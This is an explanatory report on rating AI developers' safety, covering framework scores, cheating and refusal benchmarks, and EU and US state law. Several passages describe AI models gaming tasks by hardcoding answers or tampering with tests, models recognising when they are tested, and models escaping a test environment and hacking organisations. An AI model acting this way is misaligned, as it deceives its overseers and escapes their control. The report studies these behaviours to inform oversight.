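A company's safety practices can be better or worse than the score for its written framework suggests. Stelling and colleagues give xAI as an example of a company that did not keep to its framework. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a report on the model's safety tests, although it had committed to sharing the results. A draft of its framework had also set specific limits on dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded the limits for cyberattacks, and the final framework, published the next month, no longer contained them. xAI still got 75 per cent on the criterion for telling the public about its risks.

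Stelling and colleagues reply that they chose practices which companies ought to document publicly. A low score then means that the framework, taken at face value, describes inadequate risk management, whatever happens inside the company. Companies may worry that detailed promises expose them to lawsuits, but the researchers regard that exposure as part of being accountable. This is a good defence of the scores as ratings of frameworks, but the scores don't show which company is safest, and the researchers concede that only independent audits could settle that.

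The second limitation is that SaferAI checks whether a process is present, not how good it is. A company can score well for defining a danger threshold even if it sets the threshold too high for any model to reach in time, or for promising outside audits even if it hires incompetent auditors. SaferAI offers no remedy for this limitation, because judging quality would require internal documents and data on how well the safeguards work. The wording of the scale hides the problem. A criterion scores 90 per cent if its implementation "appears complete, robust, and mature", but nobody can observe implementation by reading a policy.

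The third limitation is that the scores depend on judgement. An earlier proposal, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), warned that many criteria for frameworks are hard to measure objectively and might produce inconsistent scores. SaferAI's 65 narrow criteria reduce the problem, but a rater still has to decide whether a passage addresses a topic "partially" (25 per cent) or "moderately" (50 per cent).

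SaferAI relies mainly on extensive manual scoring and review to keep its ratings consistent. One researcher made the first 540 scores for identification, analysis and treatment (45 criteria for 12 companies), and a second made the 240 for governance. Two more then reviewed all 780, and the team revised them until little disagreement remained. The researchers read over 100 pages of policies and wrote over 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions, or roughly 130 words per score. They do not report how often they initially disagreed, which would have helped show how much the scores depend on the scorer.

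SaferAI publishes the reasons for its scores, with quotations from the frameworks, so that readers can check them. The Future of Life Institute's index keeps individual grades confidential and offers nothing comparable. SaferAI's study does contain slips. For example, in the company summaries SaferAI praises Google DeepMind for the number of councils involved in its decisions, and names three of them, but elsewhere in the study it criticises the company for removing those names from its framework. In the summaries it also describes Meta as the only company that monitors changes in risk outside its own models, although Google DeepMind scores higher on that criterion. Neither slip necessarily affects a score, but they suggest that four people struggled to keep so much text up to date while companies were revising their policies.

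### SaferAI's money and its work for G42

SaferAI is a small organisation that started in 2023. Besides rating companies, it works on technical standards and took part in drafting the European Union's code of practice for AI. Its funding page on Manifund, a website where donors explain their grants, lists six people in senior roles, with backgrounds that include aviation engineering, corporate risk management and the OECD. When Adam Gleave made the grant described there, the executive director was taking no salary and living on other grants. Gleave praised SaferAI's research but warned that its rapid growth and inexperienced leaders were likely to strain its management.

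Foundations and private donors concerned about AI safety fund SaferAI, which does not publish a full list of them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* recommended $311,000 for SaferAI from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, of which $111,000 depended on matching donations from others. The same round recommended $371,000 for AI Lab Watch, so the two raters share a major donor. SaferAI told Manifund that it could use more than €2 million in additional funding.

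The more serious conflict of interest is that SaferAI helped develop the framework of G42, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this in notes to their list of companies and to their results, and in a disclaimer above their summary of G42. G42 also says on its website that it developed the framework "in collaboration with SaferAI and METR". SaferAI does not say in the notes or the disclaimer whether G42 paid for the help, or whether anyone who advised G42 also scored it.

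In its press release, G42 credited the two advisers with helping to shape its governance and its plans for reducing risk. Governance is by far G42's best dimension, and only Anthropic scored higher on it. If the ratings had averaged only the other three dimensions, G42 would have come fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind. A company that takes advice from the people who wrote the criteria should do well on them, even if every scorer is fair. The advice may also have made G42 safer, but a score based on its written framework cannot separate the two effects.

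The evidence that SaferAI scored G42 leniently is weaker. G42's 90 per cent for external auditors looks generous, because the yearly audits it promises only check compliance. SaferAI gave G42's internal audits just 25 per cent, objecting that checking compliance is different from checking whether safeguards work. Anthropic got 75 per cent for external reviews that it openly said would cover procedure and not outcomes. But leniency of this kind would not explain G42's rank. Cutting all five of its 90 per cent scores to 50 would lower its overall score by about 2.5 points, leaving it still slightly ahead of Meta. SaferAI could have avoided the question by asking another organisation to score G42 or by leaving it out of the ranking.

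### Companies with nothing to score

The ratings cover only companies that signed the safety commitments made at the 2024 Seoul summit and then published the framework they had promised. Six signatories that published nothing, including Mistral, are therefore unrated, as are companies that never signed, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Yet having no framework would seem to deserve a 0 on every criterion. If Stelling and colleagues had given the six signatories 0, the median would have fallen from 18 to 13.5 per cent.

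The rule also gives companies a reason not to publish a framework. Cohere published a thin one and came last with 8 per cent, while Mistral broke its promise to publish one and has no score. The Future of Life Institute handles missing frameworks better. In December 2025 it gave DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud an F for safety frameworks. Large frontier developers in California can no longer legally avoid a score by not publishing a framework.

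## Safety rankings based on tests of AI models

Anyone with access to a company's models can test them, even if the company publishes no safety framework and answers no surveys. Two rankings based on such tests appeared on 1 December 2026. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from Gray Swan, a security company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, includes a measure of how often models cheat at their tasks. *Toward a safer future* (2026), from the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, introduces an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

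### How Gray Swan counts cheating

Researchers use the term reward hacking for this kind of cheating, in which a model gets credit for a task without doing it properly. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the nonprofit research institute MIRI, describes models that write the expected answers straight into their code or tamper with the automated tests that check it. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives the example of an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) that used an image generator to fake a 3D rendering. Models often learn to cheat in training. Gray Swan explains, in a passage quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, that a model rewarded for passing a check can learn to pass it without doing the work.

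Gray Swan puts each model through 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. It works out the share of runs in which the model cheated in each scenario (s), and then averages the 25 shares:

cheating rate = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₂₅) ÷ 25

A run is scored as either cheating or not, so a small shortcut counts as much as an elaborate deception. Each of the 25 scenarios can add at most 4 percentage points to the result. Claude Opus 5.5's 4.1 per cent could therefore come almost entirely from one scenario in which it always cheated, or from occasional cheating in all of them. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8 per cent, which is possible only if it cheated in at least 16 scenarios.

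The table shows eight of the 20 models that have a cheating rate. The last column gives the developer's grade in the summer 2026 AI Safety Index.

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate | Developer's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | C |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% | C |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | C+ |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% | C+ |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% | C |
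| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% | C |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 50.9% | F |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% | C |

Gray Swan thinks developers should aim for a cheating rate very close to zero, because agents get many chances to cheat in a day's work. If those chances resembled the test scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat about once in every 100 chances, Claude four times and Gemini 3.8 Flash 63 times.

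The exact rates depend heavily on the choice of tasks. In October 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a similar test called CheatBench. According to IT Brew, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate, at 11 per cent, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had the next lowest, at 39 per cent. Gemini's rate was 75 per cent and Grok's was 78 per cent. Claude cheated much less than Grok in both tests, which is some reason to trust the broad order of the models, but neither test shows how often a model would cheat in a business's own work.

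### Why a model's score is not a company's rating

Google's three models in the table have cheating rates of 8.0 per cent (Neon), 18.6 per cent (Hydrogen) and 62.8 per cent (Gemini 3.8 Flash). Some of the difference may reflect progress, since Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to an earlier generation, but Neon and Hydrogen are both Gemini 4 models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) also found differences between models from the same developer. It tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step.

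A single figure for Google requires a rule for combining these scores. The plain average of the three is 29.8 per cent. Google is far ahead of SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 if judged by its best model, but behind if judged by its worst. An average weighted by use would arguably be fairest, because a model that few people use does less damage, but outsiders would need Google's usage figures to calculate it.

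Rankings also depend on the choice of test. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that Google's models did best on another test. A company whose models rank last on a test of cheating may still have excellent protection against misuse.

Separate scores for Neon and Flash help a customer choose between them more than any company average would. They cannot replace a rating of the firm, but someone rating firms can count as evidence the decision to release a model that cheats in most runs.

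### How the Safety Index balances refusing and answering

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests. Artificial Analysis therefore measures both the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers. The harmless requests concern the same types of harm as the harmful ones, so a model can't do well just by refusing whenever a sensitive subject comes up.

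The requests come from five tests. Four are adapted from public ones (Fortress, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench), and Artificial Analysis developed the fifth to test whether models still refuse when users try common ways of getting round refusals. Scale AI's *Fortress* has just over 1,000 harmful prompts written by experts on subjects such as weapons, terrorism and financial crime, each paired with a harmless counterpart. A panel of AI models judges the answers against a checklist written for each prompt.

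Artificial Analysis combines the two rates in a mean that gives refusals more weight, because the harms covered are so serious. In this example with invented models, refusals count for two-thirds of the score in the last column.

| Invented model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Equal weights | Refusals count for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 50 | 67 |
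| Answers everything | 0% | 100% | 50 | 33 |
| Cautious | 95% | 70% | 82.5 | 86.7 |
| Permissive | 80% | 95% | 87.5 | 85 |

The permissive model comes out ahead with equal weights, but giving refusals more weight puts the cautious one ahead without any change in either model's behaviour. How much helpfulness to give up for an extra refusal is a value judgement on which reasonable people will disagree. Scale AI avoids part of the problem on its leaderboard by ranking models on harmful answers and showing the rate of needless refusals beside each score. Artificial Analysis also charts refusal rates separately, so readers can see whether a high score comes mainly from caution.

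The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns. Artificial Analysis left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy because it depends heavily on context. This makes the scores easier to defend. However, the company introduces the index by citing recent incidents in which models caused harmful side effects while pursuing their goals. A test of refusals would not detect that behaviour, though Gray Swan's cheating measure comes closer to doing so.

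### Who pays the testers

Gray Swan funds its public tests itself and keeps full editorial control over the findings, according to its press release (Gray Swan, 2026). It also has a published conflict-of-interest policy. But it carries out private evaluations for AI developers, so some of the money behind the public ranking presumably comes from companies in the ranking. Its sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, offers developers comparisons with rival models and findings they can cite when they release a product. The company also offers safety training to makers of open-weight models, who may be more likely to buy it after a poor public score.

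Zico Kolter, one of Gray Swan's founders, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's models hold the first four places in the cheating ranking. This does not show that the ranking is biased, as OpenAI may have done more to reduce cheating. CheatBench can't settle the question because it appeared before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, but running it on that model would be a useful check.

Nvidia, which makes AI models as well as chips, helped Gray Swan develop 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks, but not the cheating measure. There is no obvious sign that the partnership helped Nvidia's own models. TechRadar lists Nvidia among the developers with cheating rates in double figures, and one of its models was the easiest to break in Gray Swan's public competition in November.

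Artificial Analysis sells subscriptions to its data and private benchmarking, and its customers include companies that build AI. It worked with Nvidia and Microsoft on the list of risks behind its index. About two dozen other organisations supported the work, including several that make models, such as AI21, Naver and Nous Research. Gray Swan also supported it, and its own tracker groups general risks into almost the same five areas, so the two rankings are less independent than they look.

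Other testers disclose more about their income. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, reports in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32 per cent of its 2025 revenue came from donations by Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from donations by OpenAI employees. It had done no paid evaluations. Readers can judge a tester's independence better from figures like these than from a promise of editorial control.

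### Costs and coverage

Once a test exists, adding a model requires usage fees or computing power but relatively little staff time. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (July 2026) reports that the strength of safeguards varied enormously between leading developers, and that the nonprofit's unsuccessful search for weaknesses in the best-protected models cost about $14,200. Developing tests can cost far more. Gray Swan has paid over $1 million in prizes in the competitions that supply its tests with new attacks.

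Gray Swan's policy is to test each new release, and by early December it had reports on 78 models. Its measure of safeguards against chemical weapons covers 54 models, but its measure of cheating covers only 20. Artificial Analysis listed 56 models for its index. Keeping up with new releases is hard, because many can arrive at once. The four newest reports on Gray Swan's tracker are all dated within one week in November.

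Open-weight models are the easiest for testers to access, because the developer doesn't need to cooperate or even know about the test. DeepSeek did not answer the AI Safety Index's 2026 survey, but CheatBench includes its models. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* describes tests by Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, that covered 15 developers, including DeepSeek.

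Artificial Analysis runs open-weight models on computers it controls, without the separate filters that many services use to block dangerous requests. It tests closed models through their developers' own services. It does this to imitate a determined attacker, who could run an open-weight model without filters but could not remove them from a closed one. This is a fair way to measure what an attacker could do, but it can understate the safety of a product if a business builds it on an open-weight model and adds its own filters. It can also overstate how safe an open-weight model is against an attacker, who could retrain the model to refuse less.

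Gemini 3.8 Flash, a closed model, has the highest cheating rate on Gray Swan's tracker, although, according to Whitehead's headline, open-weight models do worst.

### Training towards the test

A developer that knows the test items can train a model to do well on them without making it safer in general. Gray Swan keeps its items private to prevent this, but outsiders then can't check whether they are fair, which matters more when the tester ranks its own customers. The secrecy is also incomplete, because testing a closed model means sending the items to its developer's servers.

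Paying customers may also have an advantage on the public tests, even if Gray Swan scores every developer the same way. On its sales page, Gray Swan promises developers a steady supply of findings to use in safety training, which may raise their scores. The training may make the model safer as well, but no one can tell from the score alone how much of the gain would carry over to other situations.

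Developers can more easily train their models to score well on the Safety Index, because four of its five components are based on public tests. Scale AI has published 500 of the Fortress prompts and keeps others private. Artificial Analysis can rely partly on its own adversarial test, and it plans to use more sophisticated techniques in future versions.

### Models that recognise a test

MIRI's review describes a Claude model that worked out which benchmark it was taking. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators then have to guess how the model would behave when it does not think anyone is watching (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). A model that cheats only when it does not detect a test would get too good a score from Gray Swan.

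A test with an obvious grader can also make a model look more dangerous than it is in everyday use. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that encouraged cheating. The model cheated readily on graded work, but in ordinary conversations it behaved as well as the normal version and refused to help with a terrorist plot. It lost that restraint when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader easy to see.

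Cheating can also distort tests of ability. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations and warned that a model may seem to have solved a hard problem when it has only exploited the test.

Gray Swan partly addresses this problem by using ordinary tasks, which should look less like a test. Artificial Analysis tries to imitate a motivated attacker. Neither method can guarantee that a model will behave the same way elsewhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, made the general point in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to know whether results hold outside the settings where researchers obtained them.

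### What happens inside the company

Both rankings mostly cover models that outsiders can use. They do not cover unreleased models or how developers' staff use them. According to Axios, even testers who get access before a release often share one connection with strict usage limits and run out of time for thorough work.

Answering this objection requires access to the company itself. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic said it did this because it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, since some of that material is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. The arrangement is voluntary and covers one company.

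## What the law assesses in the European Union, California and New York

METR has access to Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it, but the European Union can now demand access to a company's models. California and New York require some safety disclosures. None of the three grades or scores companies, or announces that a company has passed. European officials judge whether a company manages severe risks adequately, and they can order changes. State officials mostly check whether a company has published what the law requires and followed its own safety framework.

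### Europe's category for risky models

The EU's AI Act first sorts models and then places duties on the companies that make them. The current text of *Article 51* classifies a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and presumes that it does once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also add a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The category is based on what a model might be able to do, so it doesn't show how careful the company is.

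A second, much lower threshold determines which models count as general-purpose. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* sets it at 10²³ operations for models that can generate language. Companies whose models exceed it must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Companies whose models carry systemic risk must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

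Most leading Western companies show that they comply through a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta has not signed, and none of the three Chinese companies in the AI Safety Index is on the list. Many of the 21 are small firms to which the safety chapter does not apply, so the number of signatories is a poor guide to how many companies make the riskiest models.

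That chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), requires a safety framework that covers more than most companies had published voluntarily. The company must define tiers of risk and the safeguards for each tier, and estimate when it will have a model in a higher tier than its current ones. Before releasing a model, it must identify and analyse the risks and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and repeat the process. At least once a year, it must review whether the framework is good enough and whether its staff have followed it.

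The company sends the unredacted framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of confirming it. It also sends a report on each model. The AI Office therefore sees much more than SaferAI, which can score only what companies publish.

The company still sets its own tiers and makes the first decision on whether a risk is acceptable, but it has to justify both. Following the code is not "conclusive evidence" that the company has obeyed the law. Companies that have not signed must explain how they comply by other means. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that they can also expect more requests for information.

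### The AI Office's powers and first requests

These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

Christoph describes three powers of increasing severity. The AI Office can demand documents. If the documents are not enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do it, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also require a company to add safeguards, restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach €15 million or, for companies with a worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3 per cent of that turnover. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion.

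In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" and says it will use its formal powers where those discussions fall short.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during tests. On 29 August the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, and the other covered copyright and training data.

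Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission sent safety questions to about 10 companies with the most advanced models and copyright questions to about 20, TVN24 reports in *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq reports more than 30 companies in the copyright group alone, but The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) gives that figure for all the requests together, which fits Virkkunen's numbers better. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms. The Commission also sent them guidance on how to conduct an outside evaluation and is building secure facilities to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

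No finding or fine against a maker of general-purpose models seems to have become public by early December 2026, and every AI developer in Europe is unrated in the sense used for trucking companies. A favourable conclusion might never become public, because the Act protects confidential information and the AI Office does not issue certificates of good practice. Outsiders therefore cannot distinguish a company that has satisfied the office from one the office has not examined. The truck regulator's plan for a single "unfit" rating has the same problem.

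Amendments to the Act have not changed these duties. A regulation in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the regulation did not delay the obligations for general-purpose models. The newest change, a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, has applied since 2 December, as The Brussels Times reports in *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

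### California and New York rely on disclosure

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It applies to frontier developers, which are those that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a short report with every new frontier model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses. They must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

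Large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million, must also follow a published safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the role outsiders played in them. They must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

Under California's SB 53, the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but only from large developers. Smaller frontier developers also have duties under the law, but it sets no fine for violating them.

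Nobody in California is responsible for judging the quality of a framework. The attorney general can act if a large developer publishes no framework, breaks its own or makes false statements about its risks. A vague framework is easier to keep to than a precise one, so the law gives companies some reason to promise little. SaferAI marks down hedged promises in its ratings, which gives companies a reason to make firmer ones.

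New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. The first version included a yearly independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The final version drops the audit and closely follows California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* finds that the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk in the same way.

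The main differences concern enforcement:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Usual deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Fee on large developers | None | A share of the new office's costs |
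| First yearly public report | 2027 | 2028 |

The source for New York's deadlines, fees and penalties is *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki. The state's new office may matter more than these because it can write rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes that authority as broad, so New York could later require more than California without another vote in the legislature.

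The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* quotes the parts on loss of control and deception. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The hacking that OpenAI disclosed in July injured nobody and began in a test, so it might not have qualified. The AI Office could still ask about it, because its power to demand information does not require a particular kind of incident.

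California's attorney general does not appear to have announced any case under SB 53 in the law's first eleven months. The yearly reports will not be ratings. California's will give anonymous incident totals, so readers will not learn which companies had the incidents.

### Just above and just below each line

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, have almost identical businesses. In each row, Alder is just above a threshold and Birch is just below it. In the last row, both have already passed 10²⁶ operations.

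| Threshold | Birch, just below | Alder, just above |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ operations (EU) | No duties for general-purpose models | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
| 10²⁵ operations (EU) | The same three duties | Also notification, risk assessment and reduction, incident reports, security |
| 10²⁶ operations (California, New York) | Nothing under either law | A transparency report with each new model; incident reports |
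| $500 million revenue (California, New York) | The same two duties | Also a published framework and risk assessments; in New York, a disclosure statement and a fee |

Because the thresholds differ, a developer can be covered by the European law but not by the two state laws. If Birch stopped training at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations and had revenue of $20 billion, it would have no duties under the California and New York laws. In Europe it would have every duty in the table and could be fined $600 million.

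A developer's revenue is not directly connected to how dangerous its models are. A start-up with billions from investors but no products to sell could train the most capable model in the world without California or New York requiring it to have a framework. It would still have to report incidents, and the EU's computing threshold would apply if it offered the model in Europe.

### Staff and money

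The AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary answer from Virkkunen reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, drawing on Politico's reporting, gives a figure of 37 officials in the unit just before enforcement began. If the unit mainly supervises the ten or so companies that received safety questions, it has about four people for each.

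Four people could read one company's documents closely, but they would struggle to test several new models a year as well. The number of staff per company could soon fall. If the same unit had to supervise 30 companies, it would have 1.3 people for each.

Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, a European policy organisation, that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. That would be enough to supervise 40 companies at the present ratio of staff to companies. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the office is adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. If all of them joined the safety unit, it would have nearly eight people per company, but the unit already has about that many staff in total, so the 38 may be the existing team.

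The EU AI Office has been slow to hire. Its safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in September 2025, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million. Applicants also have to be EU citizens and may wait months for an answer. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a panel of 60 independent experts that supports the office. The panel helps with specialist questions but does not replace full-time investigators.

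The office's other work is growing too. The July amendments made it responsible for AI products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and the office planned to hire 53 more people for centralised enforcement and a testing scheme for new products, according to MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*.

A similar ratio can't be calculated for California or New York, because neither state seems to have published how many staff are assigned to its law or how many companies it expects to cover. The laws probably cover few companies for now, because few models have passed 10²⁶ operations. California gave the work to existing agencies and charges developers nothing for it.

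New York's large developers will share the cost of the new office. If it cost $5 million a year and five companies split that equally, each would pay $1 million. If one dropped below the threshold, the others would pay $1.25 million each. This protects the office from cuts in the state budget, but all of its money would come from a few companies with good reason to lobby for a small office.

### Federal action

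Federal action has not displaced the state laws so far. In June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to devise a way to review frontier models, and the leading companies accepted the resulting arrangement at a White House meeting in August. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the arrangement is voluntary and that the administration does not plan to publish it. The criteria for choosing models are also secret. The arrangement may give officials up to 30 days with a model before release, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that the administration had reviewed the company's Astra model.

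A voluntary review does not release a company from its duties under state law, and the public learns nothing from its results. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* explains that New York's office may accept a federal standard in place of the state's own incident reporting. California's law has a similar provision. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* mentions a report in the summer of 2026 that the White House might consider an independent regulator for AI models.

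### Whether computing power is the right test

The case for a computing threshold is mostly practical. A company can work out in advance whether it will exceed the threshold, and a regulator does not have to test thousands of models to find the few that need attention. Training at that scale is expensive, so most small firms fall below it. An office with about 40 safety staff has to be selective. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that regulators should concentrate on the few companies developing the most capable models.

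Critics reply that training computation no longer identifies those companies well. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, such as letting the model use more computing power while it works on an answer. Two models with the same training total can therefore differ greatly in ability, and a newer, more efficient model may be more dangerous than an older one that was trained with far more computation.

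This objection has limits, because the same report found that more computation in initial training still improves models, and the laws count more than initial training. SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training through rewards), and the EU counts all computation used for training. But neither total includes the computation a model uses to answer questions after release.

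A second criticism is that Europe's threshold, which dates from 2023, is too low. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany want a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the code, supports revising the threshold and giving companies a way to show that a model above it is harmless.

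Raising the threshold would help the AI Office's small staff, but it would also exempt more efficient and capable models from automatic supervision. A higher threshold or a right of rebuttal addresses the criticism that some models above the threshold are harmless, while the Commission's power to designate models addresses the criticism that some below it are dangerous.

The European Commission can change the threshold without new legislation and can add models that fall below it, but it has been slow to act. It lists the threshold as under review. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that made this review a priority for the year but postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk, which would help officials decide when to include a model below the threshold. California's officials cannot add a model below 10²⁶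 operations. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year but can only recommend changes to the legislature.

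## Proposals for official hazard levels and licensed private auditors

The laws in force mostly let developers define their own risk tiers and write their own safety frameworks. Two proposals and a California law, all from 2026, would give outsiders a larger role in judging safety. A policy outline in Washington would have the US government define the hazards and place examiners inside companies. Researchers have proposed a scale for rating how thorough an audit is. Under the California law, the state will approve private auditors, but developers don't have to hire one.

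### Hazard levels set by the government

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) is a short outline with no legal force and no named author. It may be the outline that three members of Congress, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, released in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Under the plan, the federal standards institute, the Department of Energy's national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would agree on a scale of hazard levels for AI models, with required safeguards at each level. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would check it against real incidents and publish it within six months.

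The plan is based on two existing systems. The Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities by how far the harm from an accident could spread. Laboratories that handle germs work at one of four biosafety levels, and at the highest, staff may wear sealed suits with their own air supply. In both cases people usually know the hazard before work starts, because they can weigh the radioactive material or identify the germ. A developer finds out what an AI model can do only by training and testing it, and tests miss some abilities. Officials would probably have to assign a provisional level before training and correct it later. The outline does not discuss this, and it leaves open how many levels there would be and what would put a model in each. Six months looks optimistic for that work, since SaferAI found that even the best company frameworks were weakest at setting measurable limits on risk.

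A hazard level, like the EU's category of systemic risk, describes the model, not the firm. Any rating of the firm would come from the examiners, a dedicated federal team at each company that builds the most advanced models. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would test during development whether a model's safeguards match its hazard level. Under the outline, they would deal only with national security and have no role in business decisions or content moderation. The outline's precedents are the federal examiners at large banks and nuclear plants, and the Pentagon staff inside weapons factories.

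The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a similar plan in August. It also starts with binding federal standards and government examiners. Private verifiers would join them only once the market of auditors is strong enough to resist capture by the developers.

### Four levels of assurance

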